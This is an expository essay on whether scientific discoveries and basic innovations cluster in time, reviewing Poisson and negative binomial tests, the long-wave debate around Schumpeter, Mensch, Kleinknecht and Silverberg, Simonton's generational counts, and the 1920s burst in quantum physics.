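# Do scientific breakthroughs cluster in time, and can clustering be forecast?

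## What would it mean for breakthroughs to cluster?

Major scientific discoveries often seem to arrive in runs. Between 1925 and 1928, physicists produced matrix mechanics, wave mechanics, the uncertainty principle and Dirac's equation for the electron, which cover much of what students of quantum mechanics still learn. In 2026, mathematicians working with AI solved a string of long-open problems within months. Since Joseph Schumpeter's *Business Cycles* (1939), economists have argued over whether radical innovations also cluster and set off long swings in the economy.

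Whether such runs are more than luck matters mostly to people who have to plan, such as research funders and governments. After a busy stretch, they should expect another breakthrough sooner than usual if the stretch itself raises the odds, but not if it was luck. Telling the two cases apart requires a dated list of breakthroughs, which is harder to compile than it sounds, and some idea of how the dates would fall by chance.

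### What goes on the list

For counting purposes, a breakthrough is a discovery or invention that a stated list or measure counts as major. Prizes are the usual starting point. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), for example, uses 302 Nobel Prize-winning papers and 278 "milestone" papers selected by the American Physical Society. These papers are carefully selected, but Nobel committees make awards almost every year, so a count by award year is nearly flat regardless of when the discoveries were made. Counts therefore have to use the year of discovery, and the list then includes fewer recent discoveries because committees often wait decades to make an award.

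Expert chronologies reach further back and include technology. The free statistics program R comes with a small one, described in R Documentation's *Yearly Numbers of Important Discoveries*. It gives the number of "great" inventions and discoveries in each year from 1860 to 1959, based on four pages of the 1975 *World Almanac*. Economists compile lists of basic innovations, meaning the first commercial introduction of a radically new product or process. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, says that there is no obvious objective way to pick the entries, that most compilers relied on expert opinion, and that the dates are often controversial. Penicillin, for example, is a discovery of the 1920s, because Alexander Fleming noticed it in 1928, but an innovation of the 1940s, when manufacturers first made it in bulk. Anyone merging several lists must also decide how to count innovations that appear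 in more than one. The economist Alfred Kleinknecht counted an innovation again for each source that included it, which gives famous items extra weight, while Silverberg and Verspagen counted each one once and used the earliest date.

Citation measures cover millions of papers and need no panel of experts. The simplest is the number of later papers that cite a given one. Another, the disruption index, is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the older works it drew on, as if it had replaced them. The simple count is better at finding the papers that experts honour. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) tested how well eight such indices and the plain citation count could pick out prize-winning and other honoured papers from a pool of 10.7 million. The score was, in effect, the chance that a randomly chosen honoured paper ranks above a randomly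 chosen ordinary one. Plain citations scored highest in every category, with 0.9986 for Nobel papers. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found that most Nobel papers have negative disruption scores, and that a small set of extreme papers pulls the average up. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that even a perfect disruption score may reflect only a change in whom people cite.

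The result favoring plain citation counts is a little circular, since a prize itself draws citations. Citation counts can also be biased by the type of breakthrough. Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken (2020), in *A typology of scientific breakthroughs*, found that breakthroughs answering a known open question collect more citations than those nobody was looking for, so a list of highly cited papers will tend to miss some unexpected breakthroughs.

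Patents are even more plentiful, but most of them protect small improvements. Silverberg notes that patent series are fairly smooth while series of radical innovations are extremely jumpy, so the same half-century can look steady or uneven depending on the measure. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) instead counts performance records among 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, including superconducting materials, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 lap speeds. Any solution that beats the previous best counts as a record, so nobody has to judge which ones qualify, but a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one.

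Whether breakthroughs appear to cluster also depends on where one ends and the next begins. Quantum mechanics could be listed as one breakthrough or as four, and the list with four will show a cluster largely because of that choice. Silverberg makes a related criticism of economists' work on innovation. Schumpeter wrote that a radical innovation can draw a swarm of imitations and improvements, but later studies mostly tested whether *unrelated* radical innovations fall close together, which Schumpeter never claimed.

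### What chance alone produces

Suppose a list of breakthroughs averages two per decade, a rate of 0.2 per year. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the next breakthrough happens now, given what has happened so far. In general, it can rise or fall in response to past events. In the standard model of no clustering, the Poisson process, events arrive independently of one another at a given rate, so past events don't affect the hazard rate. If the rate is constant at 0.2 per year, the hazard rate is 0.2 per year whether the last breakthrough came last week or thirty years ago.

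If μ is the average number of events in a period, a Poisson process produces exactly k of them with probability

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). For μ = 2 this gives a 13.5% chance of an empty decade, 27% each for one and for two breakthroughs, 18% for three and 9% for four. About 5% remains for five or more.

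A decade with five or more breakthroughs, at least two and a half times the average, is a one-in-twenty event. But two centuries contain twenty decades. The chance that none of them reaches five is 0.947^20, or about 34%, so there is about a 66% chance that at least one does, and historians would probably give that decade a name.

If anything, 66% is too low, because it is based on decades with fixed calendar boundaries. Crowded ten-year periods are easier to find if the period can start at the first discovery of a run. They are also easier to find when looking across many fields. If thirty unconnected fields each average two breakthroughs per decade, there is roughly an 80% chance that at least one of them will have five or more in any given decade, and people will write about that field.

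At 0.2 events per year, the average gap between events is five years, but half of all gaps are shorter than three and a half years and 18% are shorter than one. A few very long gaps raise the average. This mix of many short gaps and a few long ones looks like bunching, even though the process that produces it has none.

A Poisson process need not have a constant rate. The number of working scientists has grown enormously, and we would expect the rate of discovery to rise with it. Breakthroughs can then be concentrated towards the end of the period studied while still arriving independently. Performance records, by contrast, would become steadily rarer if every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, because the hundredth attempt would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of beating all the earlier ones. A test for clustering has to allow for any trend that would exist without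 it.

### Overdispersion, persistence and cycles

The usual measure of clustering is the variance-to-mean ratio, which is the variance of the number of events per period divided by the mean number. The variance is the sum of the counts' squared distances from their mean, divided by one less than the number of periods. A Poisson process with a constant rate has a ratio of 1, give or take sampling noise. A ratio above 1 indicates overdispersion, which means the counts vary more than expected from such a process.

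An invented century might have these counts of breakthroughs per decade: 3, 5, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 1, 0, 4. The total is 20 and the mean is 2. The squared distances from the mean are 1, 9, 4, 4, 1, 0, 4, 1, 4 and 4, which add up to 32. Dividing 32 by 9 gives a variance of 3.56, and dividing the variance by the mean gives a variance-to-mean ratio of about 1.8.

Ten decades are too few to tell whether a ratio this high reflects clustering or chance. A pure Poisson process would produce a ratio at least this high about 7% of the time, and its ratios over ten periods would mostly fall between 0.3 and 2.1. With a hundred periods, that range narrows to roughly 0.75 to 1.3.

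The ratio also depends on how events are counted. Entering every event twice doubles it, which is one reason to be wary of merged lists that count famous items several times. The length of the counting period matters too. Suppose the underlying rate rises from one breakthrough per decade in the first century to three per decade in the second. This is a regime change, a lasting shift in the rate to a new level. Counting by decade gives an expected ratio of 1.5 over the whole record, while counting by year gives 1.05, which would be easy to miss.

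The ratio doesn't reflect the order of the counts, which is what matters most for forecasting. The table shows the same ten counts in three different orders. A decade is considered busy if it has three or more breakthroughs.

| Order of the counts | Variance-to-mean ratio | Average count in the decade after a busy one |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 1, 0, 4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 1.8 | 3.75 |
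| 3, 0, 4, 1, 5, 0, 4, 1, 2, 0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

"Clustering" can mean any of these patterns. The first row shows only overdispersion, so a busy decade is followed, on average, by an ordinary one. The second row shows persistence, in which a busy period makes the following period busier than average. The third shows a regular cycle, in which busy and quiet decades alternate.

Overdispersion alone can help a forecaster estimate how often extreme decades will occur. Under the negative binomial distribution, a common model for overdispersed counts, a mean of 2 and a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.8 put the chance of five or more breakthroughs in a decade at about 10%, twice the Poisson figure. The chance of an empty decade rises from 14% to 23%. But if decades are independent, those odds are the same after a busy decade as after an empty one, so a forecaster who has only the dates of past breakthroughs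 has no grounds for expecting the next busy decade at any particular time.

Persistence does give grounds for forecasting, though weaker ones than people tend to hope for. *When is a Wave a Wave?* (Silverberg, 2005) uses the Nile as an example. The hydrologist Harold Hurst showed that the river's flow is persistent, with years of exceptionally high or low flow following each other far more often than they would by chance. It does not follow a simple cycle like the seven years of plenty and seven of famine that Joseph predicts in the Bible, which would allow very accurate forecasts. Persistence matters a great deal for designing dams and storing grain, but it isn't enough to predict which year a drought will end.

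A true cycle would be the most useful kind of clustering for forecasting, and some economists believe they have found several. De Groot and Franses, in *Cycles in basic innovations* (2005), fitted cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976. That period covers only three and a half repetitions of the 61-year cycle, which is weak evidence that it will continue. Silverberg and Verspagen, in *Breaking the waves* (2003), tested several precise definitions of clustering on their own series of basic innovations and found evidence only for the weakest, overdispersion.

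One can make a similar distinction using the gaps between events instead of counts per period. *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (Goh and Barabási, 2008) separates burstiness, an excess of very short and very long gaps, from memory, the tendency of short gaps to follow short gaps. Earthquakes in their data have both. People's emails and phone calls are very bursty but have almost no memory. Goh and Barabási take this to suggest that human activity of this kind is hard to predict, which is a little too pessimistic. When gaps are either very short or very long, the hazard rate is high just after an event and falls as time passes without another, so the time since the last event is informative even if the length of the previous gap is not. In counts per period, this falling hazard rate appears as a form of persistence.

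Persistence can also exist on one timescale and not on another. If a high rate lasted for most of a decade, five discoveries by 1926 might raise the forecast for 1927 but not for the 1930s. Yin and Wang find persistence in their performance records, where a long wait since the last record tends to go with a long wait for the next. They measure the wait in attempts, so a forecast in years also depends on the number of attempts per year.

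The dates of discoveries also don't show why a run persists. Each discovery may raise the rate of later ones (self-excitation), or an outside factor such as a new instrument may raise the rate of many at once (a shared cause). The two can produce a similar pattern of dates but lead to different forecasts of how long the run will last.

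## Do major inventions bunch together more than chance allows?

The longest-running dispute over clustering concerns basic innovations. It began with Schumpeter's *Business Cycles*, which divided the history of industrial capitalism into waves of about fifty years. According to Kleinknecht's *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (1987), Schumpeter's first wave rose from 1787 to 1814 and fell until 1842. A railway wave rose from 1843 to 1869 and fell until 1897, and another upswing ran from 1898 to 1924. Economists call these long waves or Kondratieff waves, after Nikolai Kondratieff, the Russian economist who looked for them in prices and output in the 1920s. Schumpeter thought radical innovations created the industries behind each upswing, and that the downswing came when those industries ran out of room to grow.

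Kleinknecht thinks this theory needs innovations to cluster, because innovations scattered at random would not produce swings large enough to see in economy-wide figures. Silverberg replies that Schumpeter only required an innovation to be radical enough, so a single one on the scale of the railway might be enough. Schumpeter also denied that the theory implied waves of constant length, but he still sorted economic history into cycles of three standard lengths.

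Simon Kuznets, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, reviewed the book in *Schumpeter's Business Cycles* (1940). By Kleinknecht's account, Kuznets objected that Schumpeter had shown long waves only in prices and not in output, had no evidence that radical innovations bunch, and had no convincing reason why they should. A cluster of innovations would seem to require a cluster of able entrepreneurs. Schumpeter's followers Clemence and Doody answered that founding a firm uses up an entrepreneur's ability. *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, published by the Mises Institute, reports this argument and rejects it. Kleinknecht, who wanted to rescue the idea of innovation waves, conceded that Kuznets was essentially right on all three points.

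In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch offered a list of basic innovations and a reason for them to cluster. Mensch argued that firms neglect radical new products in good times because they can make money from the technology they already have. In a depression, profits on the old products fall, and firms take the risk of introducing radical new ones. On Mensch's list, basic innovations fell into narrow clusters during the depressions of the 1880s and 1930s, while the inventions behind them were spread more randomly. If Mensch's explanation is right, the clusters come from business decisions rather than the pace of discovery.

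Mensch checked the clusters with a runs test, which marks each period as high or low and counts the unbroken stretches of each. Four high and four low periods in random order form about five stretches on average. If there are only two, the high periods are all together. The test doesn't require any particular distribution of counts, but a rising trend also produces few stretches, because the low periods come early and the high ones late.

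### How a list can create or hide a cluster

Most of the early criticism concerned Mensch's list. In 1981, John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete of the University of Sussex pointed out that Mensch had relied on a 1958 collection of case studies by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman. Jewkes and his colleagues had not meant it as a representative sample, and they were more interested in inventions than in their first commercial use. Clark and his colleagues also objected to how Mensch had selected and dated cases from it. In their reading, clustering was weaker, and strongest at the start of an upswing rather than in the depths of a depression. Kleinknecht later compared several lists and agreed that Mensch's had too few innovations from the early upswings. The better-compiled lists therefore showed two broad waves instead of two narrow clusters, and the timing was different.

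Even when compilers agree on an innovation, they may date it differently. Kleinknecht found one list that dated the steamship from the first commercially successful vessel and another that dated it from the first Atlantic crossing. Most such disagreements were only a few years. Random errors of that size tend to hide clusters, because they scatter a tight group of innovations over the neighboring years. But if compilers tend to choose a round year when they are unsure of a date, false clusters can appear in those years.

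Like Nobel committees, people who compile lists of inventions can take decades to recognize a breakthrough, so Kleinknecht called the decline in his figures for the 1960s only a very preliminary indication.

Some compilers weight innovations by importance, which requires more judgment. Haustein and Neuwirth (1982), in *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents*, scored 182 inventions and innovations on two seven-step scales, one for range of application and one for scientific and technical level. They combined the scores into weights from 1 to 100. Each step up either scale multiplies the weight by about 1.47, so placing an item one step too high on both scales more than doubles its weight. One item with the top weight counts as much as a hundred with the lowest, so it can make an ordinary year look like a cluster. Haustein and Neuwirth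 warned that their figures were "by no means exact".

Kleinknecht's repeated counting gives more weight to innovations that appear on more than one list. He combined Mensch's list (133 entries), one by the Dutch economist Jaap van Duijn (158) and Haustein and Neuwirth's (170), which together have 461 entries for 311 different innovations. Counting them repeatedly is a sensible way to give less weight to doubtful cases, but it also inflates the variance-to-mean ratio. If half of the innovations in a Poisson process count once and the other half twice, the ratio is 1.67 instead of 1.

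The compilers were not independent either. Haustein and Neuwirth's collection included 90 items that Mensch had used, and van Duijn knew Mensch's list too. An innovation that appears on all three lists may therefore reflect Mensch's judgment more than three independent ones. Kleinknecht knew about the overlap and noted that the later compilers had dropped several of Mensch's cases. He also found a similar pattern after leaving out Mensch's list, which is fairly good evidence that the waves did not come from Mensch's choices alone.

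### Kleinknecht's waves

To test the waves, Kleinknecht needed start and end dates for the busy and quiet periods. He took them from an earlier study of economic growth, which had found weak growth from 1873 to 1893, strong growth until 1913, weak growth until 1939 and strong growth until 1974. He then moved every date twelve years earlier, on the theory that growth follows innovation. The table shows the average number of basic innovations per year in each resulting period, based on Haustein and Neuwirth's list.

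| Period | Expected level of innovation | Basic innovations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | Low | 0.86 |
| 1881–1901 | High | 1.76 |
| 1901–1927 | Low | 0.81 |
| 1927–1962 | High | 1.44 |

Kleinknecht compared neighboring periods with a t-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the variation expected by chance. All three changes had p-values below 0.025, meaning that a difference at least as large in the expected direction would occur less than 2.5% of the time if the true rates were equal. The combined list showed the same pattern. A separate collection of about 1,000 "breakthrough" patents on 363 items, mostly British, also showed it, though the differences were less pronounced. That result covers only product patents, and process patents followed a different pattern. Kleinknecht found little sign of waves before the middle of the nineteenth century.

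Silverberg has two main objections to this test. The first is that a t-test assumes roughly bell-shaped (normal) data, while yearly counts of innovations are small whole numbers, often zero, and should be compared with a Poisson distribution. Silverberg calls the error fatal, but it doesn't seem to have produced the result. Haustein and Neuwirth's list has 18 innovations in the first period and 37 in the second, equally long one. If each of these 55 innovations were equally likely to fall in either period, the chance of 37 or more in the second would be about 0.8%. The t-test gave 2.2%, so it made the difference between the periods look less significant than this calculation does.

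The other objection, to the choice of periods, is more serious because any long record has crowded stretches by chance. Suppose innovations arrive independently at a constant rate of one per year. A twenty-year period chosen in advance then has about a 2% chance of containing 30 or more, but there is about a 54% chance that some twenty-year stretch in two centuries does. Anyone who tests the stretch that looks busiest will therefore often find a "significant" cluster in random data.

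The choice of periods can also hide a real pattern. The economist Solomos Solomou tested van Duijn's list using the narrow clusters Mensch had proposed and found almost perfectly random variation. Kleinknecht tested the same list with his own broader periods and found waves.

Kleinknecht chose his periods by economic growth, not by how many innovations they contained. He also tried leads of 10 and 15 years, with much the same result. But choosing periods by growth may still have led him to the stretches with the most innovations. Silverberg and Lehnert (1993), in *Long waves and 'evolutionary chaos' in a simple Schumpeterian model*, simulated an economy in which innovations arrive by a Poisson process at a constant rate and raise productivity as they spread. By chance, some stretches have more innovations than others, and growth speeds up some years after each busy stretch. An economist who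 dated the waves of growth in this economy and then counted innovations shortly before each upswing would find more than at other times. As Silverberg points out, the correlation would be real, but there would be no waves in innovation. The simulation can even make it look as if depressions trigger innovation, although in the model innovation affects growth and growth doesn't affect innovation.

This means that the p-values are too small, though it doesn't prove that Kleinknecht's waves are accidental. Nobody can work out the size of the error without knowing how strongly innovations affect growth.

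### What remains after removing the trend

Kleinknecht's test also does not account for the long-run increase in innovation. Haustein and Neuwirth had treated their innovation series as having no long-term trend, but Silverberg and Lehnert found a highly significant one. The rate of basic innovation grew by 0.5% to 1% a year, depending on the series, which amounts to a 2.7- to 7-fold increase over two centuries.

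A trend of this size can easily look like clustering. De Groot and Franses later estimated a trend of about 1% a year, which raises the rate from roughly 0.3 basic innovations per year in 1764 to 2.8 in 1976. Even if innovations arrived independently, yearly counts with this trend would have a variance-to-mean ratio of about 1.4, and counts by decade would have a ratio of about 5. When Silverberg and Lehnert removed the trend, much of the overdispersion disappeared, but the counts still varied more than they would under a Poisson process.

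In *Breaking the waves*, Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen then looked more closely at what was left. They merged van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's, and excluded Kleinknecht's because it covered too short a period. Their series runs from 1764 to 1976, with zero to eight innovations a year. They counted each innovation only once, so duplicates could not inflate the variance.

They first fitted Poisson regressions, in which innovations arrive independently at a rate λ that changes smoothly over time. In the simplest version, λ grows at a constant percentage rate. More flexible versions add squared or higher powers of time, which lets the growth rate change. In all of these versions, the variance of the count in a given year equals λ.

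The alternative was the negative binomial model, in which the variance is

λ(1 + αλ)

where α measures the excess. If α is zero, the model reduces to the Poisson. One way to picture a positive α is that each year's rate gets multiplied by a random number that averages 1, drawn afresh every year. With λ = 2 and α = 0.4, for example, the variance is 3.6, which is 1.8 times the mean.

The negative binomial model with a squared term in the trend fitted significantly better than the Poisson models, including those with more flexible trends. A Poisson model with a badly chosen trend will also leave excess variance, which one could mistake for clustering, but making the trend more flexible did not remove the excess. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that basic innovations cluster in the sense of overdispersion, meaning that their counts vary more than a Poisson model allows.

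They then tested for the kinds of clustering that would help a forecaster, and found no regular period and none of the persistence that would appear if one innovation set off others. Silverberg describes the clustering as purely random, a pattern that some models of technology, such as percolation models, can produce without any long wave. *Breaking the waves* concludes that economists who explain long waves by clusters of basic innovations have "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

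That seems fair, but the lack of persistence is less certain than the overdispersion. Suppose the four rates in the table above were the true ones, each constant within its period. The correlation between one year's count and the next would be only about 0.10, because most of the variation in such small counts is chance. In a series of 213 years, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to 0.13 in either direction, so a test that compared successive years would miss waves of this size more often than not. Tests that compare longer stretches would do better, but there are only a handful of stretches to compare. So Silverberg and Verspagen's result is good evidence against strong persistence, but rather weak evidence against mild swings that last for decades.

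A slow wave also can't be sharply distinguished from a bend in the trend. A sufficiently flexible trend can absorb a real long cycle, and Silverberg notes that an economist can also use one to produce almost any long cycle in the data left after subtracting the trend.

### Five cycles in the same data

De Groot and Franses used Silverberg and Verspagen's series but concluded that it contains five regular cycles. They fitted a Poisson regression with a constant growth rate, to which they added regular cycles. For a single cycle of length C, the rate in year t is

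λ(t) = exp[a + bt + c sin(2πt/C) + d cos(2πt/C)]

where a sets the starting level, b is the growth rate, and c and d together set the size of the cycle and the timing of its peaks. They ran this regression 66 times, once for each cycle length from 1 to 66 years, and looked for the lengths that fitted best. Then they put the best five into one model and tested each of them.

Two of the five cycles were not significant even on this test. De Groot and Franses kept them anyway, partly because changing the length of any one cycle while holding the others fixed did not improve the fit. But this shows only that they had found the best-fitting lengths, which can be found in random data too.

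The selection also weakens the evidence for the three cycles that passed. A p-value of 0.0046 would be strong evidence for a 24-year cycle if someone had proposed that length in advance. But about three of 66 candidates should have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and de Groot and Franses kept the best ones. A simple, strict correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of candidates, up to a maximum of 1.

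| Cycle length | Reported p-value | After correction for 66 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.0082 | 0.54 |
| 13 years | 0.112 | 1 |
| 24 years | 0.0046 | 0.30 |
| 34 years | 0.341 | 1 |
| 61 years | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

Only the 61-year cycle remains significant after the correction. Multiplying the p-values by 66 is a little too strict, because some of the 66 cycle lengths are hard to distinguish over 213 years, such as 60 and 61 years. The 66 lengths amount to roughly 25 separate tests. Multiplying by 25 gives p-values of about 0.12 for the 24-year cycle and 0.2 for the 5-year cycle, so neither is significant.

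Another problem with the 61-year cycle is that De Groot and Franses assumed a pure Poisson process around their cycles, although Silverberg and Verspagen had found overdispersion in the same series. This extra variance makes chance patterns larger, so p-values from a Poisson model are too small. In a test with two coefficients per cycle, like this one, a variance of φ times the Poisson level turns a p-value of p into roughly p^(1/φ). If φ is 1.3, then 0.0001 becomes 0.0008, and correcting for 66 candidates raises it to about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With 25 candidates, the cycle would remain significant until φ reached about 1.5.

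It isn't clear how large φ should be, because some of the overdispersion that Silverberg and Verspagen found could come from a 61-year cycle rather than noise. The next step would be to add the cycle to a negative binomial model with a curved trend and see whether it still improves the fit. For now, the evidence for the 61-year cycle is suggestive, and there is little evidence for the other four.

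Haustein and Neuwirth had also searched for long cycles using spectral analysis, which splits a series into waves of different lengths. They found no fifty-year cycle in innovations or any other single series. The cycle appeared only when they compared series in pairs. For example, their weighted innovation index led industrial production by 21 years, but the link's strength was only 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

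Silverberg suggests why cycles of about this length keep appearing in economic data. Many economic series fluctuate on every timescale, with the largest swings on the longest. The biggest apparent cycle in such a series will be about half the length of the record, so 100 to 150 years of statistics will tend to show a cycle of 50 to 75 years. This can't fully explain the 61-year cycle in innovations, because half of that 213-year record is about 106 years, well beyond the longest cycle de Groot and Franses tried. But slow, irregular swings of this kind would still make a good fit at 61 years more likely than their test allows.

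The 61-year cycle peaks in 1819, 1880 and 1941. The last two peaks roughly match Kleinknecht's busy periods, so the two studies probably reflect the same rises in recorded innovations, in the late nineteenth century and around the middle of the twentieth. The 1819 peak falls in the period where Kleinknecht found little evidence of waves. Kleinknecht accepted that no statistical test could show the waves recur regularly, because there had been too few of them.

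The link between innovation and the economy also changed over time. De Groot and Franses compared the sum of their five cycles with standard dates for the long waves. Between 1750 and 1850, low points in innovation matched low points in the economy. From 1883 to 1970, peaks in innovation matched the economy's low points, as Mensch would have predicted. De Groot and Franses wrote that they could not tell which pattern would hold in future.

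## Do scientific revolutions and golden ages show up as runs of discoveries?

Schumpeter and Mensch expected innovations to bunch for economic reasons. For science, the best-known reason comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on normal science, solving puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm. As *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* explains, knowledge grows steadily in these periods because researchers agree on which problems and methods are legitimate. Meanwhile, results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate. If they become serious enough, the field enters a crisis, a revolution replaces the paradigm, and normal science resumes under the new one.

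Kuhn's account has implications for a dated list of discoveries, although he did not offer it as a statistical model. Ordinary results should be spread fairly evenly over time. Discoveries that overturn or found a paradigm should come in short runs separated by long gaps, because a crisis reopens many questions at once. Counts of these discoveries would be overdispersed, and high counts would persist for as long as a revolution lasts. The runs would not follow a regular cycle, because the theory sets no fixed length for any stage. Once the new paradigm is in place, the chance of another revolution in the same field should fall, even if ordinary results come quickly.

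A forecaster who believes Kuhn should therefore look for a crisis rather than a recent breakthrough. But crises vary a lot in length. Around 1900, physicists had two unsolved problems with light. Between 1905 and 1915, Einstein solved the one about its motion, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The other concerned the nature of radiation, and *Einstein's Fluctuation Formula and the Wave-Particle Duality* (Kojevnikov, 2019) describes a crisis that lasted several decades, until quantum electrodynamics became established. Crises can also be hard to recognize at the time. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science notes that physicists applied the old quantum theory to more and more problems before they saw its limitations.

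### Counting creators by generation

Researchers were looking for runs in the history of science before Kuhn's book appeared. Rainoff (1929), in *Wave-like fluctuations of creative productivity in the development of West-European physics*, reported waves in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Waves alone are weak evidence, because random numbers produce them too, especially after smoothing. A five-year moving average of random yearly figures rises from below its mean to above it about once every ten years.

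The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber studied whole civilizations in *Configurations of Culture Growth* (1944). He concluded that eminent people appear in clusters that last from a few decades to a few centuries, with long barren periods in between (quoted in Gray, *A Measurement of Creativity in Western Civilization*, 1966). Kroeber inferred that most people born with genius had lived in cultures that gave them no chance to use it.

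Gray tried to explain the clusters by overlapping economic, social and political cycles, with creativity highest when their peaks coincided. He scored more than 6,000 artists, writers and philosophers, and the totals followed the predicted curve in 14 of 15 phases of Western history. This is a weak test, because the phases range from 20 to 200 years in length and Gray set their boundaries already knowing when the Renaissance occurred. A more basic limitation for the present question is that he left scientists out of the Western count, on the grounds that science there had grown in a straight line.

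The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton turned Kroeber's idea into a time series that includes science. For *Interdisciplinary Creativity Over Historical Time* (1975), he collected more than 5,000 creators and anonymous works from European history between 700 BC and 1899. He divided the period into 130 "generations" of 20 years and assigned each person to the one in which they turned 40 or, if their birth date was unknown, the one 25 years before their death. He counted people in two ways, once with equal weight for everyone and once with more weight for those whom the reference works cited more often. He also removed a smooth time trend.

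Simonton then compared each generation with the next. The correlation between successive unweighted counts was 0.70 for science, philosophy, literature and music together, and 0.51 for painting, sculpture and architecture. Chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.17 in a series of this length, so these correlations are strong evidence of persistence in the counts.

Suppose a generation has 20 more creators than the trend predicts. With a correlation of 0.70, and if only the previous generation matters, the best forecast for the next generation is 14 above the trend. For a century later, the forecast is only about 3 above. Forecasts for a single generation are also imprecise, because knowing the previous count reduces the typical error by only about 29%.

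Silverberg and Verspagen found no such persistence in basic innovations, but the two results are compatible because their series covers only 213 years, or fewer than eleven of Simonton's generations. With so few generations, even a correlation of 0.5 between them could easily be chance.

In China, too, the number of eminent people in a generation depended on the numbers in the previous one or two generations, according to an analysis of 141 generations in Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*. Simonton (2014), in *The Course of Cultural Genius*, reports the same for Japan and attributes the persistence to role models and mentors, who inspire and train the next generation. That would be self-excitation, but a shared cause lasting several generations, such as wealth or patronage, would produce the same correlation.

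Generational counts are too coarse to detect a short run of discoveries. If Simonton's series had continued into the twentieth century, it would have placed Schrödinger, who turned 40 in 1927, in the generation of 1920–1939, and Heisenberg and Dirac in the generation of 1940–1959, although they did their most famous work within three years of Schrödinger's. The method splits a burst of discoveries across two generations whenever young and middle-aged people both contribute to it, which also adds some correlation between neighboring counts.

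### Fame and hindsight

Golden ages can also be products of the historical record. Kroeber conceded in a letter to Gray that ratings of creativity really measure opinions of it. Gray's one failed prediction was for 1890–1910, where the score was far too high, and he blamed critics for overrating recent work. He considered any evaluation of the previous 75 years suspect. Simonton found a similar bias in a study of 2,012 Western thinkers, whose eminence depended partly on how close they lived to the present.

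A bias that grows smoothly towards the present is fairly easy to remove along with the trend, but uneven coverage is harder to remove. Suppose every generation has about 40 notable creators, with only random variation, but the surviving sources record 30% of them in some centuries and 60% in others, at random. The recorded counts will average 12 per generation in a poorly covered century and 24 in a well-covered one. Uneven coverage alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.53 between successive generations, close to Simonton's figure for the visual arts.

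Fame can produce this kind of unevenness. Once a period has a reputation as a golden age, historians study it more closely and reference works include more of its minor figures. The teachers and students of famous people, many of them from neighboring generations, are also more likely to be remembered. In Simonton's Chinese data, the numbers of major and minor figures rise and fall together. A real golden age would produce this pattern, but so would a few great names drawing attention to the people around them.

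Simonton's (2018) study of the Islamic world, *Intellectual Genius in the Islamic Golden Age*, gives some reason to think that coverage doesn't fully explain the clusters. He placed 1,283 thinkers in 53 twenty-year periods from 679 to 1707. Major contributors to the rational sciences clustered as expected, but major contributors to the religious sciences were scattered at random. If lost records or a general preference for certain centuries had created the clusters, both groups should show them. Historians could still have favored particular periods of mathematics or medicine but not of theology.

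### Physics in the 1920s

Shorter runs are best studied in a field whose discoveries have exact dates, such as physics. In 1925 Heisenberg developed matrix mechanics and Pauli proposed the exclusion principle, which limits how many electrons can share a state. Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Born's interpretation of the waves as probabilities followed in 1926. In 1927 Heisenberg added the uncertainty principle, while Davisson and G. P. Thomson, working separately, showed that electrons diffract like waves. In 1928 Dirac published his equation for the electron, and Raman discovered that molecules can change the wavelength of the light they scatter. All eight physicists won Nobel prizes for work from these four years.

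Even so, a simple count of prizewinners makes the run look only mildly unusual. The physics prize had 54 winners from 1901 to 1950, or about one a year, so four years of research might be expected to produce about four. At that rate, eight or more would occur by chance in about 5% of four-year periods, and historians single out this period because it was crowded. Prizes are a poor measure of a burst, though, because the committee can honor only a few people each year, and discoveries from a crowded period compete for those awards. Born, for example, did not receive his until 1954. The count also gives Raman's discovery the same weight as the invention of wave mechanics.

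Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, found other evidence that physics was unusual at the time. They calculated how old 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine were when they did their prizewinning work. The typical age rose in all three fields over the twentieth century, but in physics it fell first. Before 1905, about 60% of physics laureates had done their prizewinning work before age 40. According to the fitted curve, the share doing so by age 40 peaked at 78% in 1934 and fell to 19% by 2000. The share doing so by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923. Chemistry and medicine had no comparable peak.

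Jones and Weinberg suggest two reasons. Theoretical work tends to come earlier in a career, and physics became more theoretical. A revolution can also make older knowledge less useful, so newcomers have less to learn. Heisenberg, for example, nearly failed his doctoral exams because he knew little classical electromagnetism, but he developed matrix mechanics two years later. To measure the second effect, Jones and Weinberg calculated the age of the works cited by each year's 100 most-cited papers, relative to other sciences. The table shows when each of their measures peaked in physics.

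| Measure | Peak year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prizewinning work done by age 30 | 1923 | 1905–1942 |
| Share of prizewinning work done by age 40 | 1934 | 1924–1944 |
| Share of prizewinning work that was theoretical | 1933 | 1925–1942 |
| Share of laureates with a doctorate by age 25 | 1911 | 1886–1936 |
| Tendency to cite recent papers | 1935 | 1930–1940 |

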